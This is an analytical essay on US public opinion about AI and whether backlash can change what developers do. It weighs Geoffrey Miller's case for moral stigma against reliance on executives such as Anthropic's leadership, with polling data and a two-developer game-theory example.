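# Public backlash against AI: whether it can change what developers do, and why leaders' tone matters

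## What the public thinks of AI and how opinion can reach developers

Public backlash against artificial intelligence is widespread negative feeling about the technology that leads people to act, for example by voting against a candidate or a building project, marching, canceling a subscription or refusing a job. In the United States, people direct it at developers, the companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train advanced AI models, and at data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run those models. Data centers draw so much of the anger partly because they are the one part of the industry that can appear near people's homes. When a town rejects a data center, it changes where a company builds. That does not by itself change how the company trains a model, how long it tests the model or whether it releases it, though people can easily mistake a canceled building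 for an improvement in safety.

Part of a backlash works through governments. Much of the rest is social enforcement, in which people rather than the state punish conduct by shaming, shunning or boycotting, or by declining to work for a company or trade with it. Critics also accuse AI executives of tone-deafness, a leader's perceived failure to notice or respect what the public fears or resents. An executive who reads every poll can still come across this way. Salience is how much an issue weighs with people when they vote or act, as distinct from what they think of it, so someone can dislike AI for years without ever basing a vote on it.

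### How American opinion has moved

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the "more concerned" share rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in late June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults with a margin of error of 1.8 points.

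Nearly all of that rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The national figure has hardly changed since then, but the figures for different age groups have.

| Share "more concerned than excited" (%) | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
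| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Worry among adults under 30, the least worried group in 2023, has since risen 13 points. Over the same three years it fell 12 points among people aged 50 to 64, and the two changes roughly cancel out in the total.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), from a survey series run with Bentley University, reports that the share of adults who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39%. Here too, opinion changed most among young adults. The share among those aged 18 to 29 rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. A separate Gallup survey of people aged 14 to 29, cited in Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*, found that only 18% were hopeful about AI.

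Other pollsters have recorded steeper change. Axios also reported that negative views of AI in YouGov's polling rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported a Quinnipiac University finding that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year. Whether opinion "turned" recently therefore depends on the question and the starting date. Since 2023, Pew and Gallup have found no net change among adults as a whole, while YouGov has found a large one. Both Pew and Gallup have found that young people's views have soured, and I would put more weight on that than on any single national trend.

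The pollsters agree more closely on how few people are enthusiastic about AI. Only 9% of adults told Pew they were more excited than concerned, and only 9% told Gallup that AI does more good than harm. The most favorable of the main results comes from NBC News (2026), whose pollsters interviewed 1,000 registered voters between February 27 and March 3. They asked voters to rate their feelings toward AI and various politicians, parties and institutions. For AI, 26% were positive, 46% negative and 27% neutral. In the same poll, 57% said AI's risks outweigh its benefits, while 34% said the benefits outweigh the risks.

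Angelo (2026), in *People really hate AI but not as much as Iran—or Democrats*, pointed out that AI ranks near the bottom of the NBC list, below Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency. Their net scores are close, at minus 20 for AI and minus 18 for ICE, but 47% of voters felt "very negative" about ICE, compared with 22% for AI. Dislike of AI is broad but fairly mild, and mild dislike is less likely to lead people to act.

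Concern about the pace of AI development also crosses party lines. In a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research group at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% wanted it to go faster (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

Opinion worldwide is friendlier, at least on one question. Axios cited Stanford University data in which the share of respondents expecting more good than harm from AI rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, found more pessimism about jobs and inequality in Pew's survey of 37 countries. These results are compatible, since a person may expect AI to eliminate jobs and still do good on balance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are subject to American legislatures,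 courts and planning boards, but they sell worldwide, so customers elsewhere can make up for some of those they lose at home.

### Using a product and wanting it restrained

More than a billion people now use AI, and in the United States both use and distrust of it are common. In February 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans had used AI and 23% used it regularly, while 58% trusted it little or not at all. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise reported in its headline that use had risen and views had soured.

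People who have never used AI seem to view it more negatively than the public as a whole, but some users also think its risks outweigh its benefits. In YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026), 47% of all respondents expected mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 62% of people who had seen AI used but never used it themselves. In the NBC poll, 56% of voters had used a platform such as ChatGPT in the previous two or three months, and 57% thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. Those shares add up to 113%, so at least 13% of voters belong to both groups, and the real overlap is probably much larger.

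People can consistently use AI and want it restricted. One person who gives up a chatbot loses the convenience without changing the job market or the electricity grid, much as a driver who favors stricter exhaust standards would achieve little by walking to work. Competition also pushes people to use AI. An Ipsos poll from March 2026, listed in Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), found that 66% of Americans thought AI development needed to slow down and 76% felt that people needed to keep up with it. People who feel they have to keep up have a reason to want a rule that slows everyone at once.

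People also view AI's effect on their own lives less negatively than its effect on the country. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, reported Fox News polling in which the share of voters who thought AI hurt privacy was 50 points larger than the share who thought it helped. The gap was 35 points for job creation and 5 for people's daily lives. Weimer (2026), in *American See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*, described an Economist/YouGov poll in which "somewhat positive" was the most common answer about AI's effect on respondents' own lives, at 28%, though the two negative answers totaled 35%.

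Polls give limited evidence of how firmly people want AI restrained. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that campaigns for regulation, chose polls to support its case, and many of them included questions about rules that didn't mention any drawback. In one that did, a Gallup survey from September 2025, 80% of adults, including 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. But respondents didn't have to give anything up by choosing that answer. In the AP-NORC poll, Labow found that supporters of both parties gave similar weight to promoting innovation, protecting workers and keeping AI under human control, but voters haven't yet said which of these they would give up first.

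### Disliking AI and ranking it high

Few votes appear to depend on AI, which matters to a politician deciding whether to take on a wealthy industry. Every month Gallup asks Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. In July 2026, fewer than 0.5% of the 1,200 adults it interviewed by telephone gave an answer that it filed under "advancement of computers/technology," the category nearest to AI (Gallup, 2026). Government and poor leadership drew 28%, immigration 12% and the cost of living 11%. Economic problems combined drew 28% that month and, in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series, 31% in September.

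An open question of this kind counts AI only when respondents think of it first and name it. A bookkeeper afraid of losing her job to software may answer "unemployment," and a man angry about his power bill may answer "prices." The question therefore probably undercounts concern about AI, though only 1% of respondents answered unemployment or jobs in July. Polls that offer a list of answers have a different flaw, because the pollster decides what goes on the list. The nine issues that NBC News offered voters in March did not include AI.

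The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Blue Rose Research, David Shor's polling firm. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that the firm found AI quickly gaining importance and already a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. This is consistent with Gallup's results. In Gallup's July poll, abortion and the environment each drew 1% and guns drew less than half a percent, so AI can rank above all three and still be far behind prices.

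Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat from a system rigged for the elite. It also reports that 79% of the public worried that the government had no plan for industries that AI displaces. If the argument is right, AI could decide votes even if voters never rank it as their top issue, provided that candidates connect it to the cost of living.

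In the spring, few senior congressional staff expected AI to be among voters' main concerns in the midterms. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), 6% named AI and data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters, while 93% named inflation. These were guesses about voters, but such guesses influence what members of Congress spend time on. The staff were right about the economy, which was voters' chief concern in November according to Knox's *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported exit polls from those elections in which large majorities opposed a data center in their own community.

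Voters who care about AI have had trouble finding a party to reward. In September, Labow reported that 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. A party could still win voters' trust on AI, but until one does, disliking AI gives voters little guidance on whom to vote for, which keeps the issue's salience down nationally. A yes-or-no question about a building does not have this effect.

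### The routes from opinion to developers

Opinion can reach developers by several routes, some of which need far fewer people than others. Legislators can pass laws on what companies may train, how they must test it and when they may release it, but they rarely act unless they think many voters care. Courts will hear a single plaintiff with a good claim, regardless of public opinion. Customers can leave or, if they are large businesses, demand better terms. Workers can quit, refuse a project or warn the public, and a few dozen researchers with rare skills may have more influence than thousands of marchers. Investors can charge more for capital when they expect trouble, and Axios quoted a note from the investment bank Jefferies that described data center setbacks as "sapping confidence." Local officials can refuse permission to build, and a packed meeting in a small town may be enough to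 persuade them. Laws, lawsuits, customers and workers can directly affect how a company trains and releases its models. Building permits and the cost of capital mostly affect how much computing power it can get, where and at what price, so they may slow a careful developer as much as a careless one.

The alternative is to leave these decisions to the executives who already make them. Gallup found that only 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, and among adults under 30 the figure had dropped from 30% to 20% in a year. This distrust does not show that executives have poor judgment. They know far more about their systems than voters do, and they can act on a warning long before a legislature could. But they also face competitors and investors, and holding back a profitable model would help the former and displease the latter. Can law, courts, customers,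 workers, investors and local permission get developers to do what their executives might not choose to do on their own?

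## The case that moral stigma can slow AI development

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, thinks public anger can slow AI development, and that shame would slow it more than law would. He argued this in a May 2023 essay, *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development*, which he entered in a contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy on how likely AGI was by January 2043. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do any mental task a capable person can. Miller thought most forecasters concentrated on the technical difficulty and assumed that money, talent and hardware would keep growing, an assumption he doubted.

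### How stigma would starve AI research

Miller argues from moral psychology that people tend to see whatever harms them as evil, then avoid it and punish those who take part. Moral stigma is a shared judgment that an activity is wrong, and it also taints the people and firms connected with that activity. Miller's argument depends mainly on this taint. In his account, blame passes from a product to the engineers who built it, then to their employer, its investors and the firms that sell to it. As each tries to escape the blame, AI research loses staff, funding or suppliers, even if no legislature acts.

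Miller expected unemployment, sex and violence to set off the backlash. Language models were improving faster than robots, so lawyers, accountants and programmers might lose their jobs before manual workers did. These professionals are educated and politically active, and some would have savings to support them while they organized. Miller guessed this would take 5 to 20 years. He thought AI pornography, fake sexual images of real people and artificial partners would offend both religious conservatives and feminists. He also expected terrorists and stalkers to kill from a distance with drones or hacked cars. Companies would disown each attack, but the public would notice that AI was involved in all of them.

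The backlash would then restrict four things AI research depends on, starting with talent. Miller describes an extreme version in which parents disown their children for working on AI, spouses leave and landlords refuse to rent to them. He thought AI researchers would be easy to shame because they are used to prestige and could earn good money in cybersecurity or games instead.

Miller pointed out that many investors already avoid weapons, tobacco and gambling, and he expected them to add AI to the list. He thought a disgraced lab would also damage the reputation of a parent company such as Google. Some shareholders would sell, the falling price would frighten others into selling, and eventually the parent would close the lab or get rid of it. Suppliers would also face guilt by association, from chip and cloud companies to banks, law firms, caterers and janitors.

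The fourth chokepoint is law, where Miller makes his strongest claim, that stigma makes a ban enforceable. He also thought stigma usually has to come before a ban, as it did with chemical weapons and human cloning. Developers could hide from inspectors, but if most people believed the work was evil, they would watch for it among their friends, colleagues and neighbors and report it, as they would report human trafficking. That would provide surveillance that might otherwise take a police state. AI researchers, unlike traffickers, would be unlikely to frighten informants with violence. Prosecutors could also pursue AGI projects under existing laws, such as those against reckless endangerment.

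The essay rejects violence, mainly because it makes activists lose their moral advantage, and takes no position on whether a backlash would be good or bad.

### From forecast to campaign

By September 2025 Miller was advocating stigma. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025) contains the speech he gave to a gathering of about 1,200 people on the American right. He called for an immediate worldwide halt to work on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI vastly smarter than all humans, and for "a global campaign to stigmatize and ostracize anyone trying to build ASI." He told a critic afterward that regulation and treaties would not be enough and that stigma was "the main lever of social power that we have."

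*A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people*, also by Miller, focuses on individuals. He argues that people judge other people, so a campaigner who says that a company endangers every child but won't condemn its staff will sound insincere. He wants AI workers to feel intense shame and then to be able to redeem themselves by blowing the whistle on their former employers. One critic replied that telling people they are evil, rather than that their work is evil, cuts off conversation and makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually. Miller accepted that his approach would polarize people but said that a decade of polite conversation had failed.

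He introduced the conference speech by calling AI risk a human issue rather than a partisan one. The speech itself described most American AI developers as liberal atheists from the San Francisco Bay Area and accused AI lobbyists of helping "our political enemies." A press account quoted in *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI* described his panel appearance as a call for "a literal holy war" on developers. Kaj Sotala, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, wrote that he had expected to approve of an appeal to conservatives but found that much of the speech demonized all AI developers and much of the AI safety community. Sotala also worried that liberals with no view on AI might start to favor it because conservatives hated it.

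Miller answered that each audience needs arguments from its own values, such as marriage and the dignity of work for conservatives and inequality for liberals. Tailoring arguments this way is ordinary coalition politics, but it doesn't require calling one side's voters the enemy, and a recorded speech reaches both sides. Partisanship would also hurt a campaign of shame more than a bill, because a party with a narrow majority can pass a law that the other party detests. Shunning only isolates people if nearly everyone around them joins in, and an engineer whom half the country regards as a traitor can live happily among the other half. Majorities of both parties already think AI is moving too fast, so opponents of AI would give up an advantage by making the issue partisan.

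People also disagreed about who deserves the stigma. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, supported stigma for people responsible for building AGI but not for everyone "associated with" it, a group that could include people trying to stop it. Miller largely agreed, and said he did not object to self-driving cars or other narrow systems. Narrowing the target makes the campaign fairer but weakens the mechanism in Miller's 2023 essay, which relied on guilt by association to spread stigma from a few thousand researchers to their banks and janitors.

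### Whether people see AI as a moral matter

Good evidence supports the first step in Miller's argument. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, by Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, reports four studies of whether Americans object to AI on principle or for practical reasons. The first measured moral language in American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. According to Marginal Revolution's summary, *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), the study covered 69,890 headlines, AI ranked above genetically modified food and vaccines, and the sharpest rise came within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Headlines reflect how editors write, though, so the surveys that followed are more useful.

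In those surveys, between 6% and 44% of respondents opposed AI outright, depending on the application. Most of these opponents said they would still object if AI turned out to be beneficial, that a little of it was as wrong as a lot, and that it was wrong everywhere. Psychologists treat such answers as signs of moral conviction, which evidence about benefits and drawbacks does little to change. The researchers invited some participants back 75 or 573 days after the survey and gave them a task in which using AI would have helped them. AI use was 42% lower among participants whose earlier moralization score was one standard deviation (a typical spread between people) higher.

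So moral objection to AI exists, lasts for well over a year and affects behavior. But only a minority objected to any given application, and the task measured whether people would use AI themselves. Refusing to use a chatbot is much less extreme than refusing to rent an apartment to someone who trains one.

Miller's argument also depends on blame spreading from the most offensive uses of AI to the whole field. The same surveys offer some support for this. Answers about art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions were best explained by one general attitude, so a person who condemned one use tended to condemn others. In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses. They could predict 91.4% of the variation in acceptability between uses from how risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural and accountable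 each one seemed. These findings are compatible, because some people can be more hostile to AI than others across the board while the public as a whole still accepts some uses and rejects others. A scandal over artificial girlfriends could therefore lead to a rule that covers only artificial girlfriends.

In a classic moral panic, established authorities condemn a group of outsiders, and the outrage far exceeds the harm. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that AI reverses this pattern, because the industry's own leaders cultivate the alarm and profit from it. It also notes that early fears about AI companions often prove exaggerated, which counts against Miller's second trigger. Miller used executives' warnings of extinction as evidence against them, but these warnings can also make executives look responsible, and it is harder to expose an executive who has already admitted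 the danger.

Unemployment, the first of his triggers, has not jumped as expected among new graduates. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used US government survey data for June, July and August 2026 and found that unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young workers without degrees. The result held when they added people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. But a graduate working in a shop counts as employed, and Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors*, reported that entry-level hiring had dried up in the fields most open to automation, leaving many graduates in retail and food service.

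Anger depends on whom people blame, and they can be wrong. Rogelberg (2026), in *Gen Z graduates are blaming AI for their unemployment woes*, pointed to evidence that other economic forces caused graduates' troubles. Miller's trigger could work even if AI is not the cause, and the worsening opinion of AI among adults under 30 suggests that it has begun to.

### Talent

Undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in fall 2026, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). *College students are voting with their feet on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covered Goldman Sachs research on students' changes of major. These changes could mean that stigma is reducing the supply of talent, but a student who expects software to take the entry-level jobs also has a financial reason to study something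 else.

The fall in enrolment across the whole field of computing also fits Miller's theory badly. He predicted that people ashamed of AI would move to cybersecurity, games or other software, which still require computing skills, so shame should reduce enrolment mainly in AI courses. Fear of automation seems a more likely explanation.

Employers also don't seem short of applicants. Burleigh (2026), in *AI start-ups are snubbing entry-level talent in favor of Silicon Valley men*, reported that new AI companies were turning young workers away and choosing men with top degrees. Axios, in its San Francisco newsletter, described fierce demand for a small pool of top AI specialists while much of the wider tech job market struggled. Fierce demand alone proves little, since companies would also bid up pay if stigma had driven specialists out. But a company that feared a shortage of recruits probably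 wouldn't reject so many beginners.

Direct evidence on how stigma affects AI workers is scarce and anecdotal. One reply to Miller's plea came from a member of the group he hoped to shame, an OpenAI employee who worked on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). The employee doubted that the tactic would work, compared it to the methods of the animal rights group PETA, and reported being less willing to talk because other commenters had made comparisons with Nazis. But one angry employee's reaction is weak evidence of how stigma affects people who decided not to apply. Other commenters on Miller's work thought that fear of extinction had already kept some able people out of the field, which is plausible, though nobody has counted them.

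In notes to a podcast episode, Qureshi described long, off-the-record interviews with researchers at leading AI companies. Almost all of the researchers expected mass job losses and had no idea what to advise an ordinary 17-year-old. They already have the moral worry that Miller wants to create, but they have stayed and kept building AI.

Their social circles may help explain this. A critic of Miller's pointed out that AI developers mostly socialize with other developers and like-minded enthusiasts, so a stranger's contempt has little effect on them. The wider profession seems friendly to the technology too. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) discusses an analysis of employees' reviews of their workplaces on Glassdoor. Software engineers who mentioned AI were more positive than negative, while insurance claims adjusters were among the most hostile. Miller's theory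 requires the engineers' friends and colleagues to turn on them, and those people are seldom claims adjusters.

High pay also makes shame less effective. Miller himself complained that AI companies offer their staff hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars a year to ignore their qualms. If stigma did drive people to quit, those with the most qualms would probably leave first. An AI company could then lose its most cautious researchers, which might slow its work a little but also make it less careful.

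### Money and suppliers

Large technology companies have gone into debt to build more data centers, whereas Miller predicted that a parent company would cut off its AI lab to save its share price. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman expected data center construction to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history.

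Backlash can still make investors nervous, as the Jefferies note on data centers suggested. But a lender who fears construction delays is calculating risk, and will lend again once the permit arrives or the interest rate is high enough. Miller was describing disgust, which a better return is not supposed to overcome. Heavy borrowing does leave the companies more dependent on lenders' confidence than they were in 2023, but if lenders lose confidence, disappointing profits seem a more likely cause than shame.

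The evidence on suppliers is even thinner. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their own jobs to AI models, work it calls both a bonanza and bleak. These professionals supply something developers badly want, and they belong to the class that Miller expected to lead the revolt. Some evidently dislike the work but sell their knowledge anyway. The number who turned the work down is unknown.

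Miller's cascade can start only if a supplier that developers can't easily replace refuses to work with them. A caterer can afford to turn away one client, but developers can hire another caterer. Chipmakers and cloud companies could seriously hurt developers by refusing, but they are among the businesses that earn the most from AI.

### Neighbors as inspectors

Miller's claim about enforcement is harder to test, because no country has banned AGI development. It is also weaker than his comparison with trafficking suggests, because outsiders would have more trouble recognizing a breach. Trafficking victims can escape and talk, and trafficking often happens in places that neighbors can see into. Neighbors may notice a data center, but they can't tell from outside whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Almost everyone who could recognize a breach would work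 for the developer or for a firm that rents it computers.

Insiders at AI companies don't speak up as readily as Miller's argument requires. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reported on a study in which AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns for fear of damaging their reputations. Inside these companies, people who object can therefore face disapproval themselves. Strong public stigma might reverse that by making silence shameful, and a law that protected and rewarded informants would help. But only a few thousand insiders would be in a position to inform, and the billions of watchful citizens in Miller's argument would have little to report.

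### Fields with customers and fields without

Miller argues that stigma can cripple research, citing behavior genetics, evolutionary psychology and the study of intelligence and sex differences. He says left-wing critics frightened off students and researchers, cut government funding and kept the work out of leading journals. Scholars dispute how much those fields suffered and whether they deserved it. Even on Miller's account, though, these fields depended on a small number of gatekeepers. The disapproval of a few hundred people can end the career of a psychologist who needs a university post, a public grant and a favorable review from other academics.

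AI developers need far less from such gatekeepers. They hire their own researchers, pay for their own computers and can sell a model without any journal's approval. They also have a huge number of customers, while the stigmatized fields had few. One exception in genetics is polygenic screening, which estimates a person's or an embryo's traits from many genes at once. Companies now sell it and have found buyers, even though many people consider it immoral.

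Miller replies that the stigmatized fields also promised great benefits before their critics crushed them, and that a public that comes to see AI as evil will stop believing in its benefits too. That may hold for future benefits, such as cures that a superintelligence might find, but it is much less convincing for benefits people already get from AI, such as help finishing a report.

His own list of industries that many investors avoid includes alcohol, gambling and pornography. All three have been stigmatized for generations, yet they still find staff, lenders and landlords because their customers keep paying. Disapproval has had more effect on who may buy from them, where they may sell and what licenses they need.

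## The case for relying on executives and company insiders

Public disapproval hasn't driven away AI companies' lenders or most of their customers, so people who want AI built carefully have reason to look at who runs those companies. A few people decide what the leading developers train, how long they test it and when they release it. If they choose well, the public could get safer AI without a law or a boycott.

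Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, makes one of the fullest arguments for this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the danger from AI depends heavily on how people build it: what safeguards they add, how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Anthropic grew out of his theory that a company doing these things well could make its rivals' models safer too.

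### What insiders know and how fast they can act

Executives can see dangers before the public does. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, according to Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026). Voters and most legislators judge AI by the products they can use, so they are usually judging older models. Policy also goes out of date quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that advances in AI had helped make an earlier House task force's proposals obsolete, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

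Executives can also act within days. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on September 28 over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model." Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

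A careful developer can also influence its rivals, through what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top." Other companies can copy the safety methods it publishes, and they may have to match its practices to compete for staff. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Geoffrey Miller wants shame to drive scarce talent away from AI altogether, while Amodei hopes these people will choose the more careful employer.

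Companies' voluntary practices can also become law. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how such company frameworks became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Legislators find it easier to require what a successful company already does.

Amodei admits that his strategy has a drawback. A company has the most influence over its rivals when it leads, but leading also speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy and says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for safety. Outsiders can't easily check whether the strategy is justified, because they would need to know how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic.

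### Two developers and a penalty

A simple example shows why one careful developer may not be enough. Suppose developers A and B each choose between restraint (finishing safety work before building a stronger system) and racing (building it without finishing that work). Each company's points stand for whatever it values, including profit and reputation.

| What they do | Points without a penalty | Points with a penalty of 4 on racing |
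| --- | --- | --- |
| Both restrain | 8 each | 8 each |
| One races alone | 10 for the racer, 2 for the other | 6 for the racer, 2 for the other |
| Both race | 5 each | 1 each |

Without a penalty, A does better by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 10 points by racing and 8 by holding back. If B races, A gets 5 by racing and 2 by holding back. B's payoffs are the same, so both race and get 5, though both would get 8 if they held back. A conscientious executive at A can refuse to race, but A then gets 2 and B still races, because racing gets it 10 points instead of 8.

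A penalty of 4 makes restraint the better choice whatever the other developer does. If B restrains, A now gets 8 by restraining and 6 by racing. If B races, A gets 2 by restraining and 1 by racing. Any penalty above 3 has the same effect. With a penalty between 2 and 3, restraint is the better choice only if a developer expects its rival to restrain too, so a mild penalty might work if each company could check what the other was doing.

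Amodei's Race to the Top could also change the result. If recruits and customers left a racing developer for a careful one, points would shift from the first to the second. A shift of more than 3 points would make restraint the better choice even without a penalty. Amodei thinks these effects are very strong, but his evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring.

The penalty also has to apply to both developers. If it applies only to A, then A restrains, B races and they get 2 and 10, the same result as when A's executive acted on conscience alone. This is displacement, in which a restricted activity moves to a place or firm that the restriction does not cover, such as a developer in another country. If a regulator caught only half of all racing, the fine would have to be above 6 to have the same effect as a certain penalty above 3.

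The example leaves out a lot. The points measure only what developers want, but a race could badly hurt the public even if both companies made money. In reality, there are more than two developers, they can be more or less careful, and they disagree about which practices are dangerous. They also face the same choice repeatedly, so each could hold back for as long as its rivals did. That might sustain restraint without a penalty if none of them could cheat in secret.

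### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic introduced a policy that committed it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*) if it couldn't put the necessary safety procedures in place in time, even if other developers raced ahead. It dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026.

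Anthropic's reasoning closely matched the two-developer example. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the company wrote, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," as Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. An executive also said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company was claiming that pausing alone would leave the world less safe and Anthropic worse off. That might be true if its safety research and example protect people only while it stays near the front. But almost any leading developer could use the same argument to justify carrying on.

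The new policy kept some checks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside review, and includes an appendix on commitments relating to competitors. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. Frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes this quickly, but it makes the policy hard for outsiders to rely on. A promise to pause matters most when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as competition intensified. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its word, and that some now considered all such pledges worthless.

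Amodei has said that voluntary restraint won't be enough. In early 2026 he wrote that AI was such a "glittering prize" that civilization would struggle to restrain it at all (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic's warning to the world*, 2026). In a passage quoted by Lockwood, he argued that competition would make it harder to focus on the risk of losing control of AI and that "the only solution is legislation." In June, Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, compared AI development to a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026).

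In September Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes three steps. The first, which Anthropic committed to on its own, is to give independent evaluators ongoing access like employees have. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third is for governments to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic can't take the second or third step alone. Amodei opposes a complete halt, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

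In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), ABC News asked what the companies stood to gain from such warnings. One possible answer is that a speed limit for everyone would help whoever was already ahead, and Amodei does say that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up commercial advantage. The proposal could still be sound, since in the two-developer example a rule that binds both companies leaves both better off. But the possible benefit to the leading companies is a good reason for someone else to set the limit.

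### An attack on Anthropic's reputation

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) accuses the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to be the first to build it, using its safety reputation to attract investors and staff, weakening its safety pledges, and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. Miller signed it, as did two Nobel laureates and the founder of a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

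People who want AI stopped and people who want it sped up could agree that Anthropic's reputation was undeserved, but they would struggle to agree on what it should do instead. The statement demands no particular change in how Anthropic trains or tests models. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the company's share sale raised more than $81 billion, a record. Investors had little time to react to the statement before the sale, so the result is weak evidence of whether a longer campaign could make it harder to raise money.

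A campaign like this could strengthen or weaken the Race to the Top. A company that can keep a reputation for safety whatever it does has little reason to earn one, so critics need to be able to take that reputation away. But if critics punish a broken promise more harshly than a refusal to promise anything, executives may decide to promise nothing. Critics could reduce that risk by judging every developer against the same list of practices.

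### When insiders and executives disagree

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, and its members owed their duty to the mission of benefiting humanity rather than to investors. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered Altman a job, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI announced an agreement for his return, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

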